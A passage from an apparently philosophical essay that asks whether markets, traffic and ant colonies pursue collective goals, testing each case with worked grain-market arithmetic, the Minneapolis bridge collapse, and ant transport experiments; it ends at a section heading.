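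The grain market and the two roads pass this test just as easily. The market would have no price if the carts stopped coming, and the traffic pattern needs 4,000 drivers with fuel every morning. Some supporters of the approach accept such cases. *A Research Story*, from the Brussels research centre CLEA, lists social systems among the things that achieve goals, and CLEA's *The Origins of Goal-directedness (ORIGO)* suggests that goal-directedness may arise from any sufficiently rich set of interactions, including social ones. But CLEA also describes survival as the primary goal of all such systems. By that standard, the market's goal would be to keep trading, which it can do at 30 coins a sack as well as at 20.

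In *A Matter of Time*, López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026) consider returning to an attractor too permissive a test of agency. A flame, a hurricane, a thermostat and a cell can all be stable, but the standards for their stability have different origins. Somebody sets the thermostat, while a cell produces and repairs the structures it needs to stay alive. In their account, this internal repair makes a system autonomous.

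A market might partly meet that requirement, since traders mend the stalls and check the weights. But a price of 20 coins is not a structure they maintain. *Bridging the Gap* (2025) adds that a goal-directed system gathers reliable information about its environment and uses it to keep itself viable. Grain prices carry plenty of information about the harvest, but the farmers use that information to keep their own farms in business.

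### Direction from a surrounding field

McShea looks for the relevant structure outside the goal-directed thing. In his *field theory*, a larger field surrounds the thing and guides it wherever it strays. The sound of a ship spreads through the water around a homing torpedo, so the torpedo can correct its course from any position. A sea turtle that has wandered hundreds of miles can use the Earth's magnetic field to find the beach where it hatched. Without the field, neither the torpedo's machinery nor the turtle's brain would have any information about where to go.

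A field in this sense has to be physical, extend well beyond a single point and change slowly compared with the thing it guides. One billiard ball striking another doesn't count, because the effect is too local. A trend that follows from mathematics alone doesn't count either. For example, the variation within a population can't fall below zero, so a population that starts with almost none can only stay the same or become more varied. McShea presents the theory as a claim about how known goal-directed systems work, not as a definition, so he can agree with Babcock about the ball in the bowl.

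One of McShea's examples closely resembles the grain market. Mutations in the virus that causes COVID-19 tend to replace other letters of its genetic code with U. As the U's accumulate, they start to harm the virus, and natural selection opposes further increase. The share of U's should settle where the two pressures balance, and return there after a disturbance. McShea counts this as goal-directed, so it is hard to see how he could deny that the same is true of a price that settles between the pressures from buyers and sellers.

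Field theory can also cover the crew of builders who rebuild a wall that someone took down overnight, since the plans and the half-built house guide each worker. This makes it a useful account of how a system returns to an outcome. But it fits both the crew and the market, so we can't use it to determine whether the outcome is the group's goal or a by-product of what the members want.

### Simulated creatures with no energy supply

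*Agnosiophobia in a virtual agent* (Cool, Hartl and colleagues, 2026) tests Heylighen's restriction with patterns that behave as if they had goals but use no energy. The patterns live in Lenia, a computer simulation on a grid of cells. Each cell holds a number between 0 and 1, which rises or falls at each step according to a weighted average of the cells around it. Under some versions of this rule, certain patterns, which researchers call creatures, keep their shape as they move across the grid.

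The experimenters hid parts of the grid, so nearby cells could average only over the cells that remained visible. They placed four kinds of creature in ten such environments, starting each one in 360 directions. Contact with a hidden region could destroy a creature. The fourth kind usually died, but the other three tended to turn away from these regions or travel along their edges, even though nobody had designed or evolved them to do so.

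To find out why, the experimenters hid a three-by-three patch of cells at each point of a creature's body in turn. Hiding a patch on one side generally made the creature turn toward the other. Large turns happened only when the creature's shape became badly distorted and took a long time to recover. The patches that caused large turns lay close to those that killed the creature.

Cool and colleagues explain this by treating a Lenia creature's shape as an attractor. Its direction of travel is not part of the attractor, because the creature is equally stable whichever way it faces. After a disturbance it recovers its shape but keeps whatever direction it ends up with, which can carry it out of danger. Similarly, after a false accident report, the split between the two suburban roads returns to 2,500 and 1,500, but each driver may not be on the same road as before. In traffic, though, this change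 makes no difference to the total.

Lenia has no obvious equivalent of energy, so Heylighen's definition excludes Lenia creatures no matter how rich their behaviour is. Cool and colleagues take this as a reason to doubt the definition. They suggest that the geometry of attractors and basins might be enough to place marbles, Lenia creatures and people on a single scale.

The objection works only if the creatures really have goals, and the study says only "perhaps". Its explanation gives some reason for doubt, because nothing in a creature registers danger and the turn is a side effect of the process that restores its shape. With a different geometry, the same process could have steered the creature into the hidden region. The avoidance is therefore better evidence that useful, lifelike behaviour can arise without a goal than that an energy supply is irrelevant to having one.

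### Something must benefit

Bedau himself argues that the marble lacks a beneficiary. Its return to the bottom of the bowl need not do anyone any good, whereas the kidneys keep a mammal healthy and the governor helps the people who use the engine.

To support this, Bedau imagines an animal whose organ of balance works like a marble in a bowl. The animal stays upright as long as the marble stays at the bottom. He also imagines people who set a bowl and marble on a surface to check whether it is stable. In both cases the marble rolls exactly as before, but its behaviour now belongs to a goal-directed system. Bedau argues that the complexity of the animal or the person doesn't explain the difference, because a complicated solar system could also contain a simple part that settles into equilibrium, and neither the part nor the solar system would have a goal.

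The comparison doesn't quite isolate value. The animal and the person benefit from the marble, but they also already have goals, while the solar system has neither goals nor interests. So the marble's new role might come from its user's goals rather than from the benefit. Bedau also claims only that the marble becomes *part* of a goal-directed system, not that it acquires a goal itself. Okasha points out that a stag's antlers are for something, although it makes no sense to ask what their goal is. A grain market could likewise serve the town without aiming at anything.

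Bedau says something can benefit a plant only if the plant has interests of its own, which don't depend on what anyone else thinks of it. Water is good for the plant because it promotes those interests. A vortex in a draining bathtub also needs a continual supply of water, but the water isn't good for it, because a vortex can't be better or worse off. The vortex is a strong example against Heylighen's condition too, since it depends on a constant inflow, as the plant does.

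Explaining why plants have interests and vortices don't requires a theory of value, which Bedau doesn't try to give. The explanation would be circular if that theory defined a thing's good as reaching its natural goal. Bedau replies that other theories of value are available, and that two ideas can clarify each other even if neither is more basic. An investigator who doesn't know whether a market has a goal still can't start from a theory that assumes it has one, even if these replies satisfy philosophers.

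### Making mistakes

Value also helps with the problem of failure. Tugby (2024) explains in *The property of goal-directedness* that theories based on persistence and plasticity ascribe goals to systems that we have seen succeed. They do not easily account for a machine that always overshoots its target, or a cat that waits at a mousehole all day and catches nothing. Yet Babcock and McShea (2023) treat the possibility of failure as central to purpose in *Resolving teleology's false dilemma*. For example, we say that a lion *tries* to catch a gazelle partly because it often fails.

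*Mistakes in action* (Hill, Oderberg and colleagues, 2025) makes such standards essential. It starts from Nagel's idea that the parts of a goal-directed system contribute to its goal, and adds that the system must act on its surroundings at the right time and in the right way. Its main example is blood clotting. The cell fragments that start a clot detect a wound indirectly, by responding to a short chemical sequence in collagen, a protein that an injury exposes to the blood. Because the body relies on indirect signs like this, it can make mistakes. A clot may form when none is needed and block an artery, or fail to form and let an animal bleed to death.

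When a false rumour of shortage lifts the price of grain to 25 coins, a miller who buys at that price has made a mistake, but a farmer who sells has done well. We can't call the price a mistake by the market unless the market has some interest apart from theirs. A bad clot, by contrast, harms the same animal that formed it. *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, by Barandiaran and Rama, also bases the difference between success and error on how an organism maintains itself, so its account too needs a single self to maintain.

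### Whether a market has a good of its own

Invisible-hand outcomes often benefit people, so requiring only that someone benefits won't exclude them. Suppose the demand and supply figures for grain show what each further sack is worth to a miller and what it costs a farmer. At 20 coins a sack, farmers sell 60 sacks a day, and the millers gain 900 coins a day and the farmers 600. At 25 coins, they sell only 50. Even if the farmers with the lowest costs make all the sales and the rest lose nothing by taking their grain home, the total gain falls from 1,500 coins a day to about 1,458.

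The return from 25 to 20 does some good overall, since the millers gain 275 coins and the farmers lose about 233. But a rise back to 25 would benefit the farmers, so the fact that someone benefits hardly narrows down what the market could be aiming at.

We could require a benefit to the whole group, but the Braess network is an awkward case for this condition. Its traffic settles on the shortest total travel time only until the link opens, so under this condition the traffic could have had a goal before then and lost it afterwards, even though the drivers followed the same rule throughout. Bedau might accept that, since he thinks a marble can become part of a goal-directed system without rolling any differently. But a goal that comes and goes without affecting anyone's behaviour can't help us predict what a group will do.

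It therefore matters whether the market is more like the plant or the vortex. Suppose a canal opens and all the traders move to a larger market in the next town, where they all do better. The old market has closed, but it is hard to name anything that is worse off. A plant that dies of thirst, by contrast, is worse off even if nobody misses it. When we call a market healthy, we usually mean that many people can trade in it easily, which is good for those people.

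This gives a reason to deny that the market has goals, if Bedau is right that goals require interests. But the reason relies on our judgement about what can have interests, which is less clear for other groups. A trade union, for instance, can have officers whose job is to protect it even when most of its current members would rather let it close.

### Why useful patterns last

A pattern's benefits may explain why it persists, even if they don't give it a goal. The philosopher Larry Wright argued in 1973 that a thing has a function when it is there because of what it does. Animals have hearts, for example, because pumping blood helped their ancestors survive. The dissertation *"Why" Functions* (1987) defends a similar account and applies it to cultural practices as well as biology. A practice's effect can explain why the practice exists if people chose it over alternatives because of that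 effect.

The town might have tried private haggling first, then kept public offers because more grain changed hands. Matching buyers with sellers would then be the function of public offers. But this history is about the rules of trade, not the price. When the new mill opens, the price rises to 30 coins, though nobody ever selected that price over other prices.

A function also isn't always a goal, as Wright showed with freshwater plankton that move up and down over the course of a day. By his account, the goal of this movement is to keep the light around them constant, which experimenters can check with lamps. Its function is to keep their oxygen supply constant, because oxygen normally varies with sunlight. Okasha thinks the real advantage is probably something else, such as avoiding predators, but agrees with the distinction. The plankton follow the light regardless of which benefit led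 natural selection to favour the movement.

The opposite inference also fails, because a system could have a goal without a history of selection. Tugby explains that for theorists in Nagel's tradition, goal-directedness depends on how a system works now, so even one that came together by accident could be goal-directed. The intentions of whoever designed a system, whether a weapon or a market, also don't determine what goal it has, if any. A weapon might reliably pursue innocent people whom its designer never meant to harm.

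In *Rational choice, functional selection and empty black boxes* (2000), the philosopher Philip Pettit proposed that a pattern's benefits can explain its *resilience* even if nobody has ever selected it for them. Explaining resilience differs from explaining why the pattern arose or what has sustained it so far. In *virtual selection*, the pattern has not been selected but would be if something threatened it. Suppose the town has always used public offers and never considered anything else. If a new mayor tried to replace them with private haggling, traders would lose money and press for the old custom. Their interest in the custom explains why it is hard to remove, although that interest played no part in its history.

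Pettit gives self-interest a similar role in everyday behaviour. According to *Rules, Equilibria and Virtual Control* (Hindriks, 2021), his theory is that rules explain why a regularity continues and self-interest explains why it is resilient. A farmer may ask for 20 coins because everyone does, and think about his profits only when sacks stay unsold. Hindriks doubts that the evidence separates the two roles so neatly. *The Virtual Reality of the Invisible Hand* (Tieffenbach, 2016) connects the same idea to invisible-hand explanations, which can look like armchair inventions because they describe motives that people seldom have in mind.

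What Pettit calls resilience is close to persistence. Virtual selection adds a reason why the pattern would return, which is better than merely observing that it does, but it doesn't show that anyone is aiming at the pattern now. Tugby discusses an example by the philosopher Israel Scheffler, in which a cat crouches at a mousehole. The cat would go after a bowl of cream if one appeared, but it isn't crouching there to get cream. Similarly, the traders would probably defend public offers, low stall fees and the shade trees in the square, but that doesn't mean they come to market each week to preserve them.

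On the other hand, a goal doesn't have to be active all the time. Someone who wants to stay healthy still has that goal on days when she never thinks about it. So we can't dismiss a group's goal just because it would show only under threat. We need to know how the traders would respond to the mayor. Each might move his cart to a town that still had public offers, until the mayor gave in for lack of stall fees. Or they might meet, agree to keep the old market going and share the cost of defending it. Public offers would return either way, but only the traders who met would have made that their common aim.

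## Getting round new obstacles

If the mayor tried to abolish public offers, the traders' response would be better evidence of what they wanted than years of quiet trading. The psychologist William James proposed a test of this kind for telling minds from mechanisms in *The Principles of Psychology* (1918, first published 1890). Iron filings fly towards a magnet, but if someone covers its poles with a card, they press against the card forever instead of passing round its edge. Romeo also heads straight for Juliet when nothing stands between them, but if someone builds a wall there, he climbs it or finds a way round. He has a fixed end and can vary his path without limit, whereas the filings follow a fixed path and reach the magnet only if nothing happens to block them.

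A bubble and a frog differ in the same way. Both rise from the bottom of a pail of water. If someone lowers an upside-down jar over them, the bubble gets stuck against the glass, while the frog searches, swims back down and comes out under the rim.

This suggests that the criterion for having a goal is that the system finds another route to the same outcome when something blocks the usual one in a way the system has never met before. Such an obstacle is a parameter change, so the criterion demands more than persistence and plasticity do. The marble fails it, because if someone glues a ridge around the inside of the bowl, a marble released above the ridge stops there. The obstacle has to be new because a designer can prepare for a familiar one. A hospital with a backup generator keeps its lights on in a power cut, but only because an engineer foresaw the cut.

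James also described experiments that make the criterion seem weaker. A headless frog will wipe acid off its right knee with its right foot. If the experimenter cuts off that foot, the frog will often use the left one instead. Two of James's contemporaries, Pflüger and Lewes, saw purpose in this. They reasoned that a mere mechanism wouldn't switch feet, just as a trigger that fires one barrel of a shotgun doesn't fire the other when the first is empty. But the frog would also switch feet if its spinal cord had two wiping reflexes and the second started when the irritation continued.

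Even a stream of bubbles can get round an obstacle that no single bubble can. If someone holds an upside-down jar of water over the bubbles in a pool and keeps blowing, the trapped air pushes the water out until it fills the jar, and new bubbles then slip under the rim and rise to the surface. Similarly, when a landslide dams a river, the water rises until it spills over the lowest point and runs on to the sea, although the river has no goal of getting there.

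### Learning which world one is in

Requiring the system to learn would exclude the bubbles and the river. The reviewer who suggested learning as the difference between Flint's robot and his tree argued that an agent can steer any of a large class of worlds towards an outcome without knowing beforehand which one it is in, so it has to learn this as it goes. Without this requirement, the reviewer warned, pandemics and runaway global warming would count as the same sort of danger as advanced AI, although they need very different remedies.

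Flint's program for finding the square root of two fails this requirement. If the problem changed to finding the square root of three, the program would still settle at 1.414 unless someone rewrote its formula for the slope. Romeo, by contrast, could arrive at a house he had never seen, try several doors, and know by the second evening which one was unlocked.

Markets are harder to exclude. When a new mill opens, farmers who have never seen that happen soon learn from their sold-out stalls that they can ask for more, and the price climbs to 30. If markets also get round obstacles, they seem to meet the whole criterion.

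### Prices under a cap

The best evidence that markets get round new obstacles comes from attempts to suppress prices. When a government caps the price of bread, the price on the label stops rising, but queues form, the bread gets worse, and shopkeepers keep loaves back for friends or for customers who pay extra. When a government bans trade with a country, goods arrive through third countries. When a currency collapses, people trade in foreign money, goods or favours. The response differs each time, but trade continues. Perhaps, then, the market always directs scarce goods to whoever will give most for them, whether in money, time, risk or connections, and has no particular price as its goal.

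We can check this on the grain market, where millers want 100 − 2*p* sacks a day at a price of *p* coins and farmers bring 3*p*. If the town caps the price at 10 coins, half the equilibrium price, farmers bring 30 sacks but millers want 80. If the sacks go to the millers who value them most, the last one sold is worth 35 coins to its buyer, because millers would want 30 sacks at a price of 35.

Millers who value a sack at more than 10 coins will start arriving early, and the queue will grow until only the buyers of those 30 sacks are willing to wait. If an hour of any miller's time is worth 5 coins, the wait will reach 5 hours a sack. The *full price*, which counts waiting and side payments as well as money, is then 10 + 25 = 35 coins.

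So the suppressed price does return in another form, but it goes to 35 coins, not 20. Anyone who thought the market was aiming at 20 would have to say that it overshot by 15. Anyone who thought it was aiming to supply the town would have to say that it failed, since it now supplies half as much. The traders' combined gain falls from 1,500 coins a day to 375, and 750 coins of that loss is waiting time, which benefits nobody.

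Bribes raise the full price just as much if they go to somebody who doesn't grow grain. A clerk who hands out the sacks could collect 25 coins for each, and the millers would again pay 35 in all. But farmers would still receive only 10 coins a sack, so they would have no reason to bring more.

Smuggling works differently because the extra money reaches the farmers. Suppose they can sell at night, and that fines and precautions cost them *r* coins a sack on average. If millers pay *p*, farmers keep *p* − *r*. Purchases match sales when 100 − 2*p* = 3(*p* − *r*), which gives *p* = 20 + 0.6*r*. If *r* is 25, millers would pay 35 and farmers would keep 10, so smuggling would be no better for anyone than the legal market with its queue. As *r* falls, the price falls from 35 towards 20.

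| | Farmer keeps per sack | Miller's full price | Sacks a day | Combined gain a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cap | 20 | 20 | 60 | 1,500 |
| Cap of 10, with a queue | 10 | 35 | 30 | 375 |
| Smuggling at a risk of 15 coins | 14 | 29 | 42 | 735 |
| Smuggling at a risk of 5 coins | 18 | 23 | 54 | 1,215 |

Queueing and smuggling push the full price in opposite directions, but traders do both to benefit themselves. A miller queues to get ahead of other millers, and he buys at night because he and the farmer both gain. The only thing all four rows share is that the amount millers want at the full price matches the amount farmers bring. Calling that match a goal is as empty with a cap as without one.

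A suppressed price also does not always come back. If the town gave out the 30 sacks by lottery and managed to prevent bribes and resale, the winners would pay 10 coins and the other millers would go without. Those without grain would want it as much as before but have no way to bid for it.

### The Minneapolis bridge collapse

The I-35W motorway bridge over the Mississippi in Minneapolis collapsed during the evening rush hour on 1 August 2007, killing thirteen people. It had carried about 140,000 vehicle trips a day. In *Traffic Flow and Road User Impacts*, Zhu and Levinson (2010) used road sensors, surveys and satellite tracking of volunteers' cars to study how traffic adapted.

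Traffic counts on the other bridges rose by about 94,000 trips a day. The I-94 motorway bridge alone carried 41,000 more trips a day than before, and traffic on the Washington Avenue bridge rose by 54 per cent. Total crossings fell by 46,000 a day, or 6.3 per cent. Some of the missing trips may have moved to three bridges that were not counted again, and some people took the bus, changed their destination or stayed at home.

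To see how long this took, Zhu and Levinson drew five rings around the site and counted the motorway traffic entering each between 6 and 10 a.m.

| Approximate radius of ring | Fall in traffic a week after the collapse | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 miles | 67% | Settled by about 24 August, more than 40% below its old level |
| 2.5 miles | 25% | Recovered by 28 September |
| 5.5 miles | 6.5% | Recovered by 24 August |
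| 8.5 miles | No notable fall | Stayed stable |
| 15 miles | No notable fall | Stayed stable |

The total number of cars joining the region's motorways in the morning hardly changed, so most drivers were still travelling but avoiding the area. For several weeks they left room on roads that would have been their quickest route. When the state closed part of Highway 36 that May, after months of public notice, traffic fell only in the innermost ring and adapted almost at once. When motorway ramps near Oakland, California, suddenly collapsed the same spring, traffic dipped and gradually recovered, though the effect was smaller than in Minneapolis.

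Minneapolis traffic did very well by the criterion of getting round new obstacles. When a ten-lane replacement bridge opened in September 2008, it reduced total travel costs in the region by only 0.2 to 0.3 per cent, because people had already adapted thoroughly. But the state had helped them by turning another road into a motorway the day after the old bridge collapsed and by adding a lane to the I-94 bridge.

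The old traffic pattern did not fully return when the bridge was replaced. The new bridge carried about 120,000 trips a day soon after it opened, and in May 2009 its traffic was still 14 per cent below the level of two years earlier. Fuel prices and the economy explain part of the fall, but traffic on the nearby stretch of I-94 was about the same after the reopening as in 2006. Zhu and Levinson suggest that some drivers had grown used to their new routes or did not want to go back to the scene of the disaster. If the earlier split of traffic among the bridges had been a collective goal, drivers could have restored it once the new bridge opened. People could still get to work after the collapse, but each of them wanted that regardless of any collective goal.

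### Inherited adaptability

Iron filings don't want anything, so if a heap of them ever went round a card blocking their way to a magnet, we would have to look for a goal in the heap or for some force we had missed. A group of people is different because each member has goals. If a theatre's main door jams, the audience leaves by the side doors because each person wants to get out. The crowd has found a new route to the same outcome, but we can explain this by the goals we already knew its members had.

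Requiring a group to learn doesn't remove the difficulty, because the members do the learning too. Measuring how widely the group can search doesn't remove it either. *Collective intelligence*, which extends James's idea from single minds to groups of cells and animals, considers how large an area of space and time an agent can search for other paths to its goal. A grain market draws on what thousands of people know about harvests and roads, so it would score well on this measure even if each person used that knowledge only for their own benefit.

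When an obstacle to a group is also an obstacle to its members, the group adapts because they do. The price cap cost individual farmers and millers money, and the bridge collapse made individual drivers late. A sharper test is to block the outcome the group supposedly aims at while leaving each member's private incentives unchanged. Members who care only about their own affairs then have no reason to act differently, so the outcome stays blocked. If members do change their behaviour to restore it, something other than private gain must be motivating them.

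Suppose someone believes that a grain market is aiming at a price of 20 coins a sack. The town then starts charging farmers 5 coins for every sack they sell and paying millers 5 coins for every sack they buy. At a price of 25, a farmer still keeps 20 coins and a miller still spends 20, so they trade 60 sacks, as before. At a price of 20, both amounts would be 15, and millers would want 70 sacks while farmers brought only 45. The price therefore rises to 25 and stays there. Traders with a common aim of 20 could have agreed to hold the price at that level, but traders who care only about what they themselves keep or spend don't mind what the price is as long as that amount stays the same.

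The two suburban roads can be used for a similar test of whether drivers are jointly pursuing short trips. At the usual split of 2,500 and 1,500 cars, every trip takes 35 minutes. Suppose the city installs a traffic light where all 4,000 cars leave the suburb, before the roads divide. The light delays each car by one minute for every 100 cars above 2,000 that took the northern road the day before. A driver waits equally long whichever road she takes, and her own choice changes the next day's wait by less than a second, so her reasons for choosing a road are almost unchanged.

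At the usual split, everyone now waits 5 minutes and each trip takes 40 minutes. If 500 drivers moved to the southern road, the waiting would stop. Northern trips would take 30 minutes and southern ones 40, so half the drivers would save 10 minutes and nobody would lose time. A group pursuing short trips could arrange this, perhaps by taking turns on the slower road. But drivers who each look for the quicker road would find both equally quick, so 2,500 would stay on the northern road and 1,500 on the southern.

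The builders in Flint's sealed chamber could pass a test of this kind because, unlike the drivers, they have a foreman and a blueprint. If they earn the same hourly wage whatever they build, a missing wall doesn't reduce anyone's pay, but they still rebuild it because the foreman compares the house with the blueprint and the bricklayers follow his instructions.

A negative result means little unless the members could have noticed the change and done something about it. Drivers who didn't know how the light worked would stay at 2,500 and 1,500 even if they cared about one another's journeys. Formal tests that vary the consequences of actions have the same problem.

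### Ants in a maze

Experimenters can more easily control what ants know and what stands in their way. Longhorn crazy ants are about 3 millimetres long, and when they find food too large for one ant, they carry it home together. Dreyer, Haluts and colleagues used this habit to give ants and people the same problem in *Comparing cooperative geometric puzzle solving in ants versus humans*. Both had to move a T-shaped load through three chambers joined by two narrow slits (Weizmann Institute, *Ants vs. Humans*, 2024). The experimenters built the maze in different sizes for single ants, groups of about 7 and groups of about 80, and for single people, groups of 6 to 9 and groups of 26. The ants mistook the load for food, while the people had agreed to take part.

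The obvious move, pushing the long end of the T through the first slit, doesn't work. Marco Giancotti's *My Notes on: When Ants Are Smarter Than People* reports that very few single ants solved the puzzle. Small groups solved it about half the time, and large groups always did, given enough attempts.

No ant in the large groups understood the maze. In Dreyer and colleagues' model, an ant that has just taken hold of the load pulls towards the nest for about ten seconds, then tends to pull in whatever direction the load is already moving. One newcomer makes little difference in a large group, so the load keeps its direction. It slides along a wall until it reaches an opening, and occasionally drifts away and meets the wall somewhere else. Simulated ants that followed this rule performed much like the real ones. The researchers describe the load's steady motion as a short-term memory that the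 group has and individual ants lack.

Other experiments with ants found similar behaviour. *Ant collective cognition allows for efficient navigation through disordered environments* describes labyrinths of small cubes scattered at random over a board. The ants laid a trail through each one while fetching morsels of food, then had to carry home a ring too wide for many of the gaps they had used. Each labyrinth was used for only one trial, so the ants couldn't learn a route for the load. In *Emergent oscillations assist obstacle negotiation during ant cooperative transport* (2021), groups that met an obstacle stopped heading for the nest and swung the load from side to side, which helped them get round it. The ants' average effort towards the nest can't explain that motion. *Individual versus collective cognition in social insects* (2017) adds that random movement can free a load from a dead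 end without any ant noticing that the trail has led her the wrong way.

Unlike Minneapolis traffic, these groups get round obstacles that defeat their members. This adaptability does not come from the individual ants, but the group's destination may, since each ant pulls towards the nest when she first takes hold. The maze is therefore good evidence of a collective *ability*, but much weaker evidence of a collective goal beyond what the ants separately pursue. Sliding along a wall until an opening appears is also closer to what the bubbles do under the jar than to Romeo's search for a way in.

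The human groups, by contrast, had a clear collective goal, since the volunteers all knew they were trying to get the load out. In some trials the experimenters forbade speech and gestures and had people wear masks and sunglasses. Only about 17 per cent of these groups solved the puzzle in fewer than 13 attempts, compared with about 60 per cent of people working alone. According to the Weizmann Institute's *Collective problem solving ants vs. humans*, people gave up their own well-considered ideas to join the consensus, so the groups tried the most obvious moves first. Groups that could talk did about as well as individuals, or slightly better. A group's skill at getting round obstacles is therefore a poor measure of whether it has a goal.

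### A colony stuck on the longer trail

Following others helps ants in the maze, but it can also keep a colony on a bad route. Ants that find food mark the way home with scent, and other ants follow the marks. *Key Factors for the Emergence of Collective Decision in Invertebrates* explains that a colony can choose the richer of two food sources even though no ant compares them. Each ant only adjusts its trail-laying to the quality of the food it finds.

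A simple model shows how the same process could go wrong. Suppose a trail forks into two branches, one half as long as the other, and ants choose between them in proportion to the square of the scent on each. Ants on the short branch return sooner and mark it twice as often. If old scent fades within an hour and the short branch now has *s* times as much scent as the long one, it will have 2*s*² times as much an hour later.

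If both branches open together with equal scent, the ratio of scent on the short branch to scent on the long one goes from 1 to 2 and then to 8, and soon nearly every ant takes the short branch. An observer might well conclude that the colony was seeking the shortest way home. But if the long branch has carried all the traffic for days before the short one opens, and a few strays leave a tenth as much scent on the short branch, the ratio falls from 0.1 to 0.02 and then to 0.0008, so the colony stays on the long branch. The short branch takes over only if it starts with more than half as much scent as the long one.

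The ants follow the same rule in both cases. Each branch is an attractor with its own basin, and the colony's history determines which basin it starts in. This is good evidence that the model colony wasn't seeking the shortest route in the first case either. But we can't conclude the same about every group that keeps to an old route, because creatures with goals also have habits. Many of the Minneapolis drivers who avoided the new bridge presumably still wanted a quick trip.

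### Ants that clear the way

One experiment comes close to blocking a collective outcome without hindering the group's members. In *Ants engaged in cooperative food transport show anticipatory and nest-oriented clearing*, Fonio, Mersch and Feinerman (2025) noticed that while some longhorn crazy ants carry a large item of food, others remove gravel from the path ahead. The researchers replaced the gravel with beads 1.5 millimetres across, which can stop a large load but are easy for an ant to walk around or over.

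In one set of trials, 70 to 75 beads filled a narrow corridor. A shared load took a median of 182 seconds to get through, compared with 13 seconds when the corridor was empty, because the ants had to remove most of the beads first. For a single ant carrying a crumb, the beads raised the median from 1 second to 2. Beads pinned to the floor of a wider passage made no significant difference to single ants.

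The ants cleared beads mainly when they had to carry food together. They removed 259 beads in four trials with a large piece of food, but only 12 in six trials with a pile of crumbs of the same food, which they could carry home separately. They concentrated on beads between the load and the nest and dropped them out of the way. The ants thus cleared a path for the group even though the beads hardly affected any ant on her own, which is the kind of behavior the sharper test is meant to detect.

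Fonio and colleagues then investigated what made the ants start clearing beads. Of the ants that removed a bead, 97 per cent had just been close to a scent mark that another ant had left within the previous two seconds. Only 8 of the 18 ants that cleared beads in one trial had touched the food, so this wasn't necessary. Contact with other ants didn't matter either, since ants that removed a bead had met about as many others beforehand as ants that left one alone. Once an ant had started, she no longer needed a mark for each bead, and one ant cleared 64 in a row.

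Ants returning from a large piece of food left such marks 77 per cent of the time, compared with 24 per cent for ants returning from crumbs. A large load also attracted many more ants. This explains why ants clear beads when a load needs a path, even though a clearing ant may know nothing about the load.

To separate the effect of the marks from that of the load, the researchers offered the ants oil from canned tuna. The oil excited the ants so much that about 90 per cent of them left marks. Some of them then cleared beads, even though there was no shared load for the beads to obstruct.

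Fonio and colleagues conclude that no ant represents the purpose of the clearing, and that its goal-directedness emerges at the level of the group. The first conclusion is well supported, but the second depends on what we count as a goal, because the tuna experiment suggests that ants respond to fresh marks whether or not clearing helps the group. Gravel is also a common obstacle where these ants live, so natural selection could have built in the response in advance.

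The sharper test rules out private gain, but a fixed habit that usually serves the group can still pass it. This is especially likely with worker ants, which have few private interests that could conflict with the colony's. To detect such a habit, an investigator can remove the outcome that the behaviour is supposed to serve, as the tuna experiment did. If the ants had been clearing beads to help move a load, they should have left the beads alone when there was no load.

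## Responding to changed consequences

The tuna experiment removed the load that clearing normally helps the ants move, and some ants cleared beads anyway. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) uses a similar idea to define agency. Roughly, an agent is a system that would adapt its *policy*, or rule for choosing actions, if its actions affected the world differently. Taking whichever road is quicker is an example of a policy.

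Suppose a firm sets its price to make the most profit, and a rock happens to be the perfect size to block a pipe. The price and the rock are each ideal for producing a certain result. If customers became more sensitive to price and the firm found out, it would probably charge a different price. The rock would stay the same size even if the pipe were wider, so it was ideal only by accident. The marble doesn't respond to changed consequences either, since it rolls to the bottom of the bowl whether its arrival does nothing or sets off an alarm.

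Kenton and colleagues describe a mouse in the middle of three squares. Cheese lies on the right nine times out of ten and otherwise on the left. The floor is icy, so the mouse reaches the side it chose three times in four and slips to the other side the rest of the time. By choosing right, it gets the cheese 70 per cent of the time (0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1). A mouse that wants cheese will learn to choose left if the experimenter starts putting the cheese mostly on the left, or if the cheese stays mostly on the right but the ice now usually carries the mouse to the side it didn't choose.

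The mouse needs time to learn, so the experimenter has to keep each change in place over many trials. These are parameter changes, whereas moving the cheese once would be a state disturbance.

Two further checks show why the mouse responds.

1. Cut the choice off from its effects, for example by carrying the mouse to a random square whatever it does. A mouse that chose for the sake of cheese no longer has a reason to respond when the cheese moves. The marble's resting place, by contrast, shifts when someone tilts the bowl, whatever that place leads to.
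2. Give the mouse the same chance of cheese on every square. If it then ignores changes in the ice, it cared about its position only as a way to get cheese.

The proofs behind this method assume that agents know about every change and respond optimally. Agents that act out of habit, like the Minneapolis drivers who stayed away from the new bridge, can therefore fail the test even though they have goals.

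### Two changes to the Braess network

With the link open and no toll, all 4,000 drivers on the Braess network cross both bridges, and each trip takes 80 minutes. A planner would send only 500 of them over the link. We can test the claim that the traffic is nevertheless trying to limit the harm from congestion by changing that harm, first for other people and then for the drivers.

First, families move into new flats beside the bridges, where fumes from slow traffic make them ill. Every driver reads about this in the newspaper. But the fumes don't affect anyone inside a car, and a driver who went back to an old route would still take 85 minutes. If drivers care only about their own trips, all 4,000 keep using the link. Their continued use rules out a concern for everyone harmed by congestion, but the drivers could still be pursuing short journeys for themselves as a group.

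Second, the city charges a toll on each bridge equal to the value of the delay a driver causes others when traffic follows the planner's split. At that split, 2,250 cars cross each bridge, and one more car would delay each of them by a hundredth of a minute, or 22.5 minutes in all. If every driver values an hour at 12 coins, the toll is 4.5 coins.

1. At first, the link route costs a driver 40 minutes on each bridge plus two tolls, which is 125 minutes' worth. An old route costs 40 minutes on one bridge, 45 on a motorway and one toll, or 107.5. Drivers start to leave the link.
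2. As they leave, each bridge carries fewer cars and gets quicker.
3. When 500 drivers remain on the link, each bridge takes 22.5 minutes. The link route now costs 45 minutes of driving and 45 in tolls. An old route costs 67.5 minutes of driving and 22.5 in tolls. Every route costs 90, so nobody gains by switching.

Total travel time falls from 320,000 minutes to 258,750, the lowest possible. Each driver is worse off at first, because travel time plus the toll is equivalent to 90 minutes, up from 80. But the tolls bring in the equivalent of 101,250 minutes a day. If the city shares this equally among the drivers, each gets back about 25 minutes' worth, which brings the average below 65.

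A group minimising its total travel time would have sent 500 cars over the link from the start. It would have kept the number at 500 after the toll, because a toll doesn't change how long any trip takes. The actual traffic on the link fell from 4,000 cars to 500 when the toll changed what each driver paid. Drivers had not responded to an earlier, large change in how congestion affected other people.

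The traffic light outside the suburb changed what drivers could achieve together but hardly affected anyone's reasons for choosing a road. The toll does the opposite, but both tests lead to the same conclusion.

### Whose aim the toll serves

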